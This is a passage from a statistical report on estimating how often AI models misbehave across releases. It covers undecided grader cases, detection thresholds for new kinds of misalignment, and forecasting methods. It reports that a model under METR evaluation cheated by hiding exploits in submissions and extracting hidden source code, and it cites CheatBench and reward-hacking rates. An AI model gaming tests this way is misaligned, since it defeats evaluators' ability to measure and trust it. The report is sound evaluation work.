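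The procedure of Saerens and colleagues also begins by filling in cases at the old rate, but it then refills them at each new estimate. If the analyst refilled the 1,000 answers at 2.4%, recalculated, and kept going, the estimate would climb to 6%, the rate among the labelled answers. Each round closes only one-eleventh of the remaining gap, so an analyst who stopped after a few rounds would still report a rate close to A's.

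Double counting is harder to notice when the grader already reflects the old rate. If a classifier is trained on A's answers, few of which are bad, the average of its probabilities for B is pulled towards A's rate. This produces the 4.1% in the table. An AI grader may be biased in the same way if it is told in its instructions that the behaviour occurs in about 2% of answers. If the developer treats the result as an independent measurement and averages it with A's record, the estimate counts A's rate twice.

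Even Meehl and Rosen's rule causes this error if the developer uses it to label answers for counting. Suppose 0.5% of A's answers showed a behaviour. At that base rate, an answer the grader flags has only a 31% chance of being bad, so the likelier label for every flagged answer is "clean". An analyst who relabelled B's answers on that basis would find no bad ones, even if B's true rate had risen to 6%. Overruling the flag is reasonable for a single answer when A's rate still applies. To find out whether it does, the developer has to count the flags before anyone overrules them.

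## Cases that are ambiguous or fit no category

Real answers are sometimes harder to sort into bad and clean than the ones described so far. A grader checking whether B falsely claimed to have finished its work may find that B did most of the work and was vague about the rest. The grader knows the category but can't decide whether the answer belongs in it. At other times the grader can see what the model did, but no category on the list describes it. An evaluator can at least bound the effect of undecided answers, but has no record from which to build a prior for a new kind of behaviour.

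### Bounds for undecided answers

Suppose that 6 of B's 100 answers show the behaviour, 80 do not, and the graders cannot decide about the other 14.

| Treatment of the 14 undecided answers | B's rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as clean | 6.0% | None is bad |
| Fill them in at A's rate | 6.3% | 2% are bad |
| Drop them | 7.0% | They are bad as often as the decided answers |
| Count them all as bad | 20.0% | All are bad |

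The first and last rows are worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed around 1990 for data with missing values. They assume only that each undecided answer is really either bad or clean. If q is the share of undecided answers that are bad, then

**B's rate = 6% + 14% × q**

and q can be anything from 0 to 1. Testing more answers does not help if graders remain undecided about 14% of them. With sampling error included, the range for B runs from about 2.8% to 28.9%. A test of 10,000 answers would remove nearly all of that sampling error but leave the range from 6% to 20%.

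The 6.3% figure is the hardest to defend. A's 2% describes all of A's answers, most of which were probably easy to classify. Answers that graders struggle to classify are likely to be bad more often. If the developer assumes only that undecided answers are bad at least as often as decided ones, the lower bound rises to 7.0%, which rules out 6.3%. Filling in the gaps from A's record also counts that record twice if the developer later combines the result with it.

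A prior may narrow the bounds if it describes undecided answers in particular. Suppose experts re-examined 50 undecided answers from A and found 15 of them bad. If undecided answers from B are similar, q is about 30% and B's rate is 10.2%. The Wilson interval for 15 in 50 runs from 19% to 44%, which gives B a range of 8.7% to 12.1%, before any sampling error in B's own test. The range should be wider if B writes differently from A or the graders now give up more quickly.

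When only 14 answers are undecided, it is usually better to have experts judge them directly. If the release limit is 10%, the experts only need to find out whether more than four are bad.

Undecided answers can also obscure the difference between versions. Suppose A's graders could not decide about 1,000 of its 20,000 answers and recorded them as clean. A's rate is then between 2% and 7%. B's is between 6% and 20%, so B could be anything from 1 point better to 18 points worse. But if the same fraction q of undecided answers is bad in both versions, B is worse by 4 + 9q points, which is at least 4. The developer can therefore be fairly sure that B is worse without knowing either rate precisely.

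Sometimes an answer is undecided because the definition is so vague that experts with all the facts would still disagree. The developer can report these answers as a separate category. *Don't Pass@k* gives each category its own weight in the final score. If an undecided answer counts half as much as a bad one, B's score is 13%. The weight reflects how seriously the developer takes a borderline answer, so the 13% is not an estimate of how many answers are bad.

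### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat disputed cases can change a result far more than this. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could see what the model had done in these runs, but the model's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored them.

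| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The results differ by a factor of more than 20, partly because of how METR calculates a horizon. METR fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If the model passes nearly all the long tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the longest of them, where it has no data. Dropping the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

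Counting cheating as failure measures honest ability correctly only if the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Dropping the runs assumes that the model would have solved those tasks about as often as others of similar length, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting the runs as successes measures whether the model can pass the test by any means. The intervals in the table do not include the uncertainty about which rule is right. They also assume that METR detected cheating correctly, but any cheating it missed would have counted as success even under the rule that treats cheating as failure.

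METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In this report's terms, METR gave much of the weight to the prior because its own measurement was so uncertain.

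### Why the trend cannot choose the definition

Of the three figures, the trend makes 270 hours look unlikely, but it cannot settle whether 11.3 or 71 hours is right. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, came out about 20 weeks before METR's evaluation. Extending the three trends described earlier from that point gives forecasts of 20 hours for the trend since 2019, 25 for the one since 2023, and 36 for the one since 2024. All three forecasts are inside the intervals for both 11.3 and 71 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts from the two slower trends are closer to 11.3 hours, and the forecast from the fastest is closer to 71.

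Later results do not settle the question either. METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, the update gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about one working week and finds that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release in September, that pace would put GPT-5.6 Sol's at about 26 hours in June. This rough figure mixes different sets of tasks, and it too falls between the two candidates.

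Even a very precise trend would be a bad basis for deciding whether cheating counts as failure. METR's trend comes from results in which it does, so the trend predicts only the next result under that rule. If earlier models cheated less, the trend under another rule could have a different slope. Picking whichever rule brings the new result closest to the forecast is also circular. If a model's abilities jumped, the evaluator would choose the rule that hid the jump and report that the trend had continued.

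Some changes in definition matter less for a trend because they affect every model alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different estimates of how long the tasks take people. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Models cheat at different rates, however, so changing the rule on cheating would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon much more than that of a model that rarely cheats.

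The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the decision the results will inform. A company that wants to hand over long programming jobs needs to know how often the model completes them honestly, so cheating should count as failure. For someone worried about a model escaping its restrictions, being able to extract hidden source code is itself a dangerous capability, and recording it only as a failed programming task would be misleading. An evaluator can choose a rule for each purpose before the test and also report the results under the other rules.

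Evaluators also define cheating differently. CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, places ready-made solutions where a model will come across them and counts deliberate use of them as cheating. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) explains that the tasks do not expressly forbid this, so some of these cases might not count under METR's definition. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a CheatBench cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the same model's rate of reward hacking, or optimising its score instead of doing the task, was 4.1% on a test by the security company Gray Swan.

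The choice of tasks may explain part of that gap. Infobae reports that on CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain tasks involving games and in 100% of the knowledge-work scenarios. A developer should not use a record from one of these tests as a prior for another unless it has run at least one model on both.

### New kinds of behaviour

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability, the first time it used the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The institute also saw the models do original, experimental security research on their own, which it had not observed before,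 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures provide a prior for how often the next model will solve the test, although that prior would have been badly wrong. A list of categories that omitted original security research provides no prior for how often a model will do it.

Software may still produce an estimate for a behaviour that nobody checked for in the old answers. *Don't Pass@k* starts every category with a count of one, then adds the old and new results. Suppose the developer adds a fourth category for such a behaviour to three existing ones and enters A's 20,000 answers. The estimate for the new category is 1 in 20,004, or 0.005%. That figure comes entirely from the arbitrary starting count and the size of A's record.

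Past releases can give a rough idea of how often new behaviours appear. Williams and colleagues know of one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the three version changes in the GPT-5 series. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next release brings another is 40%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 81%. This estimate may justify setting aside time for an audit, but it doesn't predict what the behaviour will be or how often it will occur.

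### The detection threshold

A developer can search for new behaviours and work out how common one would have to be for the search to find it. Williams and colleagues took this approach in their third registered hypothesis, which was that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. An automated audit would search the conversations for behaviour that fitted none of the 20 categories, and a separate step would decide whether each candidate was new.

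The researchers assumed that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and that there would be at most 10 new types. They wanted no more than a 5% chance that any sufficiently common type would fall short of 10 occurrences. Dividing the 5% among 10 types gives each a limit of 0.5%. The threshold θ* is therefore the lowest rate for which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N answers) ≤ 0.05/10

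For N = 700,000, θ* is about 2.9 per 100,000. At that rate, a behaviour would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold depends heavily on sample size. For A's 20,000 answers, it would be about 100 per 100,000, too high to find most of the behaviours in the GPT-5.4 study. The limit on the number of new types matters much less. Allowing for 100 types instead of 10 would raise the threshold only from 2.9 to 3.4 per 100,000.

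The assumption that the audit never misses a type with 10 occurrences is the weakest part of the argument. If the audit detects only a fifth of individual cases, and it still takes 10 detected cases to identify a pattern, the threshold rises from 2.9 to 14 per 100,000. Only one of the 20 known categories was rarer than 2.9 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic, but eight were rarer than 14. If the audit cannot detect a behaviour at all, for instance because the model's reasoning shows no sign of it, a larger sample would not reveal it, however common it is.

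Williams and colleagues tested the audit on one known example, the calculator hacking described earlier, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. They later audited a simulated deployment of that model and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. They call this "limited positive evidence" because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. At its rate under GPT-5.4, calculator hacking would appear about 250 times in 700,000 answers, compared with the 20 expected for a behaviour at the threshold.

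One success in one attempt is also compatible, at the 95% level, with an audit that finds only 5% of new types. The AI judge of customer-transaction agents described earlier found about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had identified. It worked on a different problem and may have been a worse tool, but an audit with that success rate would miss a new behaviour about four times out of five.

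A developer could test its audit by hiding the list of known categories and counting how many the audit rediscovers. If the audit found all 20, the developer could be 95% confident that its success rate on similar behaviours is at least 86%. To test the threshold fairly, the developer should remove examples of the common behaviours until each occurs only 10 to 20 times. Even then, a new behaviour might be harder to recognise than one the developer has already named.

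### The Good-Turing estimate

The detection threshold applies to each new kind of behaviour separately, so many very rare kinds could all stay below it and still add up to a substantial problem. For example, a thousand kinds that each occurred once in 100,000 answers would together affect 1% of answers. In that case, though, the assumption of at most 10 new kinds would be badly wrong.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the combined probability of everything not yet seen. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to their wartime work at Bletchley Park. Biologists now use the method to judge how many more genomes they need to sequence to find most of the variation in a population.

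Raw frequencies cannot provide such an estimate because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they assign all the probability to kinds that have already appeared. The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

**chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n**

where n is the number of cases and f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. To see why this works, imagine removing one case from the sample and asking whether its kind appears among the others. It does not if, and only if, that kind was seen once. The share of such cases in the sample therefore approximates the chance that a fresh case will be new.

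Suppose the developer sorts A's 400 bad answers by what went wrong and finds 30 kinds, 8 of which appear once. The chance that A's next bad answer is of an unseen kind is about 8/400, or 2%. Since 2% of A's answers are bad, bad answers of unseen kinds make up about 0.04% of all its answers, or 40 per 100,000.

The estimate is imprecise in small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case expected squared error is about 0.61/n for a sample of n cases. For 400 cases, that means a typical error of up to 3.9 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate, though the error is smaller for most collections of cases. B's six bad answers are far too few for a precise estimate. If four of them were the only examples of their kind, the estimate would be 67%.

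The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the cases. A developer who treats invented search results and invented calendar entries as separate kinds will find more kinds that occur only once, and so get a higher estimate, than one who groups both under invented tool results. The developer should fix the level of detail before counting and use the same level for every version.

The method's most important limitation for a new release is that it assumes the next case comes from the same source as the others. The developer can use A's 400 bad answers to learn how incomplete its knowledge of A is, but it has to collect and sort bad answers from B to learn how many new kinds of behaviour B's training has introduced.

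### Relabelling past cases

When an evaluator discovers a new kind of behaviour in a new model, the earlier version has no recorded rate for it because nobody looked. If the developer mistakes that missing rate for zero, they may blame the new training for something the earlier version had been doing for months.

A developer who adds a category while grading B's answers must also apply it to A's stored answers to compare the two fairly. Suppose 2 of B's 6 bad answers are of a new kind, and the developer moves them into their own category. B's rate for the old category falls from 6% to 4%, although B has not changed. The developer must then check A's 400 bad answers and move any that fit the new category. If a third of them do, A's rate for the old category falls to 1.3%.

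The 19,600 answers that A's graders passed as clean also need checking, since the new category may cover behaviour that the old instructions allowed. The developer can check a random sample of them. If 3 of 1,000 show the new behaviour, probably about 59 of the 19,600 do. This rough estimate is enough to show that the behaviour did not begin with B.

Evaluators should not estimate a category's rate from the cases that suggested it. They are more likely to notice a behaviour, and create a category for it, in a sample where it is unusually frequent, so the two cases among B's first 100 answers may exaggerate how common the new behaviour is. The developer should write the definition, then apply it to fresh answers from B and to A's stored ones. It should also check the grader's errors on both versions, because a definition based on B's examples may miss the same behaviour when it appears in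 different words in A's answers.

Developers already revise old figures for similar reasons. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's scores on OpenAI's challenging prompts because the graders had changed since OpenAI first published the scores. METR re-estimated older models on its larger set of tasks and concluded that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

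If A's answers no longer exist, the developer may be able to run A again on stored prompts. If it can't, it should leave A's entry blank and begin the record with B. It will then have its first prior for the behaviour when it evaluates the version after B, and it should give that prior little weight until several releases have shown how much the rate changes.

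## Tests of which source predicts better

A developer can calculate how much weight to give an earlier version's record from the typical change between versions and the typical bias of its tests. It rarely knows either figure well, so it also needs evidence of which source has predicted better. Few researchers have collected such evidence for language models. Williams and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They replayed old conversations to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and compared those forecasts with the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

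### Simulation against the previous rate

The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the observed rate is θ, the score is

−[θ·log p + (1 − θ)·log(1 − p)]

and lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the rate they really believe, a property that statisticians call proper. For rare behaviour, the penalty for predicting p, compared with a perfect forecast, is about

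θ·log(θ/p) + p − θ

The penalty is 0.19θ for predicting half the true rate, θ, and 0.31θ for predicting double. Both penalties are proportional to θ, so an error of a given factor is penalised more when the behaviour is common. GPT-5.4 presented fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, so the penalty for the same factor of error is about 70 times as large for fabricated facts.

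Simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was worse because of a few common behaviours. The rates in the table are per 100,000 answers. The last column gives simulation's score minus the previous rate's score, multiplied by 100,000, so positive numbers mean the previous rate predicted better.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulated GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Difference in score |
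|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| The other 15 together | | | | +1.9 |
| All 20 | | | | +64.6 |

Simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but the rate rose. These two results almost cancel out, so most of the total comes from calculator hacking, whose rate the simulation badly underestimated.

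To see whether the difference could be chance, the researchers recalculated the average with every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the 20 differences, just over a million in all. If the two forecasts were equally good, each combination would be equally likely. Simulation did at least as well as it actually had in 66% of them (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that simulation beats the previous rate.

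The test also had little chance of supporting that claim, because three categories dominate the average. If simulation had predicted better in all three and the other 17 had cancelled out, p would still have been about 0.06. The score suits someone who cares about the total number of bad answers, but a developer that cares equally about each kind of behaviour would learn more from the count of 11 in 20, which is close to a tie.

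### The registration and the corrections

Williams and colleagues registered the categories, the measurement period, the scoring rule and the statistical tests before GPT-5.4's release. Their April revision replaced only the forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors, both of which had favoured simulation. One was the mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, described earlier. The other was in the code that turned results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts (its tests on prompts that earlier models handled badly) into predicted rates.

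The next table shows the average difference in score at each stage, again multiplied by 100,000. Negative numbers favour simulation.

| Forecasts | Against the previous rate | p | Against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before the team saw the outcomes | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

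The typing error, one wrong number in one of 20 categories, accounts for the whole change in the main result from −7.8 to +3.2.

The researchers say that the corrected result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory, although its p-value is below 0.05. They were right to make the corrections, and they are more credible because both went against their own method. But only the March forecasts existed before the release, and these didn't significantly beat either baseline. They are the fairer guide to what OpenAI would have learned from the method when deciding whether to release. The April forecasts are a fairer guide to what the method can do now, because they used a better simulation.

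### Predicting the direction of change

The previous-rate baseline always predicts no change, so it cannot predict that a behaviour will become more common, whereas Simulation and Challenging Prompts can. Williams and colleagues compared these two methods on nine categories of harmful content over three releases, which gives 27 predictions of a rise or a fall.

| Real change in the rate | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
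|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Three of the six larger changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. Its tests never provoked extremist content from any of the four models, so each comparison was a tie, which counted as wrong. On the other ten larger changes, simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. Counting the ties as wrong is fair, because a test that returns zero for every version is useless for forecasting, but the ties don't show much about how well such tests predict when they do find failures.

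The advantage also comes mainly from the earlier releases, whose outcomes the researchers could have known. For GPT-5.4, each method got seven of nine directions right. Simulation got all four of the larger changes right, and Challenging Prompts got two. Across all the tracked categories, including misalignment, simulation, which needs no specially written prompts, was right about 84% of the larger changes.

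### Whether a large gap gives advance warning

GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and in eight of those the simulated rate was closer to the true rate than the previous rate was. In the other nine categories, the simulated rate was closer in three. It therefore seems better to rely on the simulation when behaviour has changed and on the previous rate when it hasn't.

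A developer can't follow that rule, because it learns the size of the change only after the release. The pattern is also partly true by definition. If the rate has changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the previous rate is off by less than that factor and is hard to beat. A simulation that was always wrong by a factor of 1.75 would predict better than the previous rate in every category where the rate changed by more than that, and worse in the rest, even though it was equally inaccurate in both groups.

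Before the release, the developer knows how far the simulated rate is from the previous one. If a large gap usually meant that the simulation was right, the developer could use the gap to set the weights. The next table tests this with the published rates for the nine content categories over three releases. A large gap is a factor of 1.5 or more, and the forecast that is off by the smaller factor wins.

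| New version | Simulation won after a large gap | Simulation won after a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 12 | 11 of 15 |

The simulation was the better predictor slightly less often when the gap was large, so a large gap was no reason to prefer it. On the paper's smoothed rates for all 20 GPT-5.4 categories, it predicted better in four of the eight categories with a large gap and seven of the other 12. Large gaps were also a weak sign that the real rate was about to change much. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after seven of the 12 large gaps and six of the 15 small ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

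For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted steep falls from GPT-5.1 in violent wrongdoing (from 19.7 to 6.2 per 100,000), self-harm (5.5 to 1.3), harassment (70.4 to 29.2) and violence (11.3 to 5.6). None of the four actual rates fell by more than about a fifth, and two rose slightly. Anyone who took the predicted falls as evidence of a safer model would have been wrong in all four categories, probably because something in the simulation had lowered the predicted rates together.

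The change from the old version's simulated rate to the new one's is a somewhat better signal, since a constant bias in the simulation cancels out. When the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new version's simulated rate predicted better than the previous rate in nine of 12 cases, compared with nine of 15 otherwise. But the three failures were again violent wrongdoing, self-harm and violence in GPT-5.2, so this signal would not have prevented them. Three releases are too few for a developer to tell whether either signal is worth using, though a large gap is still a good reason to read the simulated answers and look for a fault.

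### Averaging the two forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared the previous rate and the simulation as competing forecasts, but their figures can also be used to test an average of the two. The table uses the midpoint of the two forecasts in each of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories. The penalty is the total shortfall from a perfect forecast, multiplied by 100,000, and the typical error is the geometric mean of the factors by which the forecasts were off.

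| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Penalty | Penalty without lying about tools | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous rate | 171 | 73 | 1.80 times |
| Simulation | 235 | 234 | 1.75 times |
| Average of the two | 123 | 105 | 1.70 times |

The average of the two sources had a lower penalty and a smaller typical error than either source alone. Its lower penalty depends on one category, because the previous rate would have had the lowest penalty if lying about tools had not tripled. The average still has the smallest typical error when that category is left out. Under the scoring rule, the average's penalty can never exceed the midpoint of the two sources' penalties, here 203, so averaging also protects a developer from relying on the worse source alone.

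One release is not enough to show that half is the right weight. If the developer blends the logarithms of the two rates and measures squared error, the best weight on the previous rate for GPT-5.4 would have been about 68%, or about 16% without calculator hacking. The simulation's very large error in that category came mostly from a difference between the test software and the real product, which OpenAI says it has since fixed. A developer should give the simulation most of the weight if it believes such faults are gone, but should be much more careful if it expects the next version to expose another.

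### A prior worth two observations

Ergun and colleagues tested prior weights directly, on a different problem. Their entry to the AIMS competition, described earlier, predicts a system's success on benchmark items from its average score on other benchmarks and a few new results. During development, they scored the predictions on 79 system-benchmark pairs after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 observed results.

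They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The next table shows the effect of changing only the number of observations the prior was worth. The average covers all six stages, with the first and last weighted half as much as the others.

| Observations the prior is worth | Average score | Score after 31 results |
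|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| 8 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| 32 | 0.229 | 0.192 |

A prior worth 32 observations clearly made predictions worse. After 31 new results, it still had half the weight, and predictions using it scored no better than those using the lightest priors had after about five results. The light priors all led to nearly the same final score because the new results had outweighed them.

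The historical averages did not improve the predictions. Replacing every system's average with 50% gave a score of 0.1996, compared with 0.2003 when the averages were used. Before any results came in, the historical averages scored 0.253, slightly worse than guessing 50% every time. The first three results accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement that came with new results.

This is weaker evidence against old records than it looks. The prior came from the same system's results on other benchmarks, and two benchmarks can differ far more in difficulty than two versions differ in skill. For 46 of the 79 pairs, the predictor lacked enough matching history and used an overall average of 50.7%, which could hardly do better or worse than predicting 50%. Ergun and colleagues also tuned their method repeatedly on these pairs, so the exact best value of 2 may not hold elsewhere.

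The result agrees with the rule for converting variation into observations. With a mean of 50%, a prior worth two observations implies that success rates typically lie 29 percentage points from the mean. When rates vary that much, a few new results predict better than any average of old ones. To find out how well an earlier version's record predicts, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a prior based on that version's results on the same benchmark.

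### Old trials in a simulated update

*Don't Pass@k* does use an earlier version's results as the prior, but its versions are simulated. The simulation described earlier started with eight imaginary models, whose average accuracy on 30 questions ranged from 30% to 75%. To imitate an update, the researchers slightly changed the distribution from which they drew a model's chance of success on each question, then drew new chances from it. Over 50,000 such updates, the ranking of the eight models changed about 86% of the time, though the old and new rankings were usually similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

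Old trials improved the ranking when there was only one new trial per question, but counting 16 of them made it worse once new trials had accumulated. The break-even rule gives a similar answer. By a rough calculation, these updates typically change a model's average accuracy by about 6 percentage points. One trial of all 30 questions measures that average with a standard error of about 8 points, so even a perfect record of the old model is only as informative as about two new trials per question. Counting 16 old trials as if they were new therefore gives them far too much weight unless there are very few new trials.

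Because the researchers chose how much the models changed, the simulation can show that giving old trials too much weight does harm, but not how many old trials a real developer should count. The simulation also redraws the updated model's chance of success on each question, so a question the old model always got right may now be difficult. Real successors probably succeed and fail on many of the same questions as the old model, which would make old results more informative. The paper leaves practical guidelines on how many old trials to count to future work.

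### Predicting benchmark scores from older models

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* has the advantage of using real models in order of release. It collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. The first is general capability, which raises scores on every benchmark, and the second separates benchmarks by subject. A few results from a new model are enough to estimate both numbers, and its remaining scores can then be predicted from the pattern in older models' scores.

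In the test on 27 new models described earlier, the median error fell from 9.2 points with one score from the new model to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Some of that improvement is an artefact, because the researchers count every score they reveal as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 40 published scores and they reveal ten, the reported median is about a third of the way up the other 30 errors, ranked from smallest to largest. A developer should therefore expect errors larger than 2.6 points on the benchmarks it hasn't run.

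The researchers also tested which older models are useful for prediction. They divided the models into thirds by release date and used three scores from each model in the newest third to predict its other scores. Predictions were better when the record was the middle third than when it was the oldest. Removing the models whose results most resembled the new model's made predictions worse. Removing all models from the same company had no clear effect, although one of the two tests narrowly missed the paper's threshold for significance. For benchmark scores, the best reference class may therefore be recent models with similar strengths, whoever made them. For misbehaviour, a company's own releases are usually the better choice, for the reasons given earlier.

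None of the 12 prediction methods in the paper simply copies the predecessor's score, which would be the most relevant comparison here. The results therefore don't show how much the new scores and the other models add to that forecast.

However, the researchers also trained a small model to estimate, before anyone runs the benchmark, how wrong each prediction will be. It bases the estimate on how much different prediction methods disagree and how well the old data cover similar models and benchmarks. Among the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with about 4.6 overall. A developer could run in full only the benchmarks whose predictions looked unreliable.

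Nothing comparable exists for misbehaviour. The benchmark researchers had 2,604 observed scores to learn from about when their predictions fail, while the GPT-5 series has 60 forecasts of misbehaviour, many of them correlated.

### Signals that an answer will get worse

An update that raises average accuracy can still make some previously correct answers wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that would identify those answers in advance. A developer that keeps the old version running faces the same choice between an old and a new source on each question, and can use the old version's answer when the new one looks likely to be worse.

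The study covers five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus a much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. All the models are open and small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the five main updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. The six benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

The simplest signal is the new model's confidence in its answer. Other signals compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probability the new model assigns to its answer than the old model does. Sheng and Lu measured how often a signal ranks a randomly chosen regression above a randomly chosen answer that did not regress. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

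On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 as a predictor. But that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and in real use a developer doesn't know which questions those are. When the researchers included all the questions, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong. On harder mathematics and programming, comparisons between versions more often added useful information beyond confidence, but the best signal changed from one update to the next. Combining several signals seldom beat using the best one alone.

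How difficult the old model found a question didn't explain the regressions either. On MMLU-Pro, answers the old model had been unsure about were much more likely to regress, with scores from 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, a programming test, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so the old model's confidence was often useless there.

The most practical experiment sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This fixes some regressions but also discards new answers that are better than the old ones. The paper reports three cases.

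| Update and benchmark | Regressions caught using confidence | Regressions caught by comparing versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Only the Gemma case gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, and they say real use would need separate data for choosing them.

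Each model answered each question once, under settings that always select the most probable next word. Some regressions may therefore come from questions where the leading answers had nearly equal probability in both versions, so that a small change in the model changed the answer. The study is evidence that disagreement between versions doesn't reliably show which one is right, even when researchers can inspect the models' internal probabilities. It doesn't test large commercial models or unwanted behaviour.

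### Why accuracy and misbehaviour need different weights

For predicting benchmark accuracy, the evidence favours combining a weak prior from earlier versions' record with a few new measurements. Using the same weights for rare misbehaviour would be a mistake.

A small test gives much more information about a common outcome than about a rare one. With 31 answers and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 18% of the rate. To get the same relative precision, a developer needs about 1,500 answers for a rate of 2% and about 155,000 for a rate of 20 in 100,000. A developer can test whether a model is good at mathematics in an afternoon but may need a large simulation to estimate how often the model encourages hatred.

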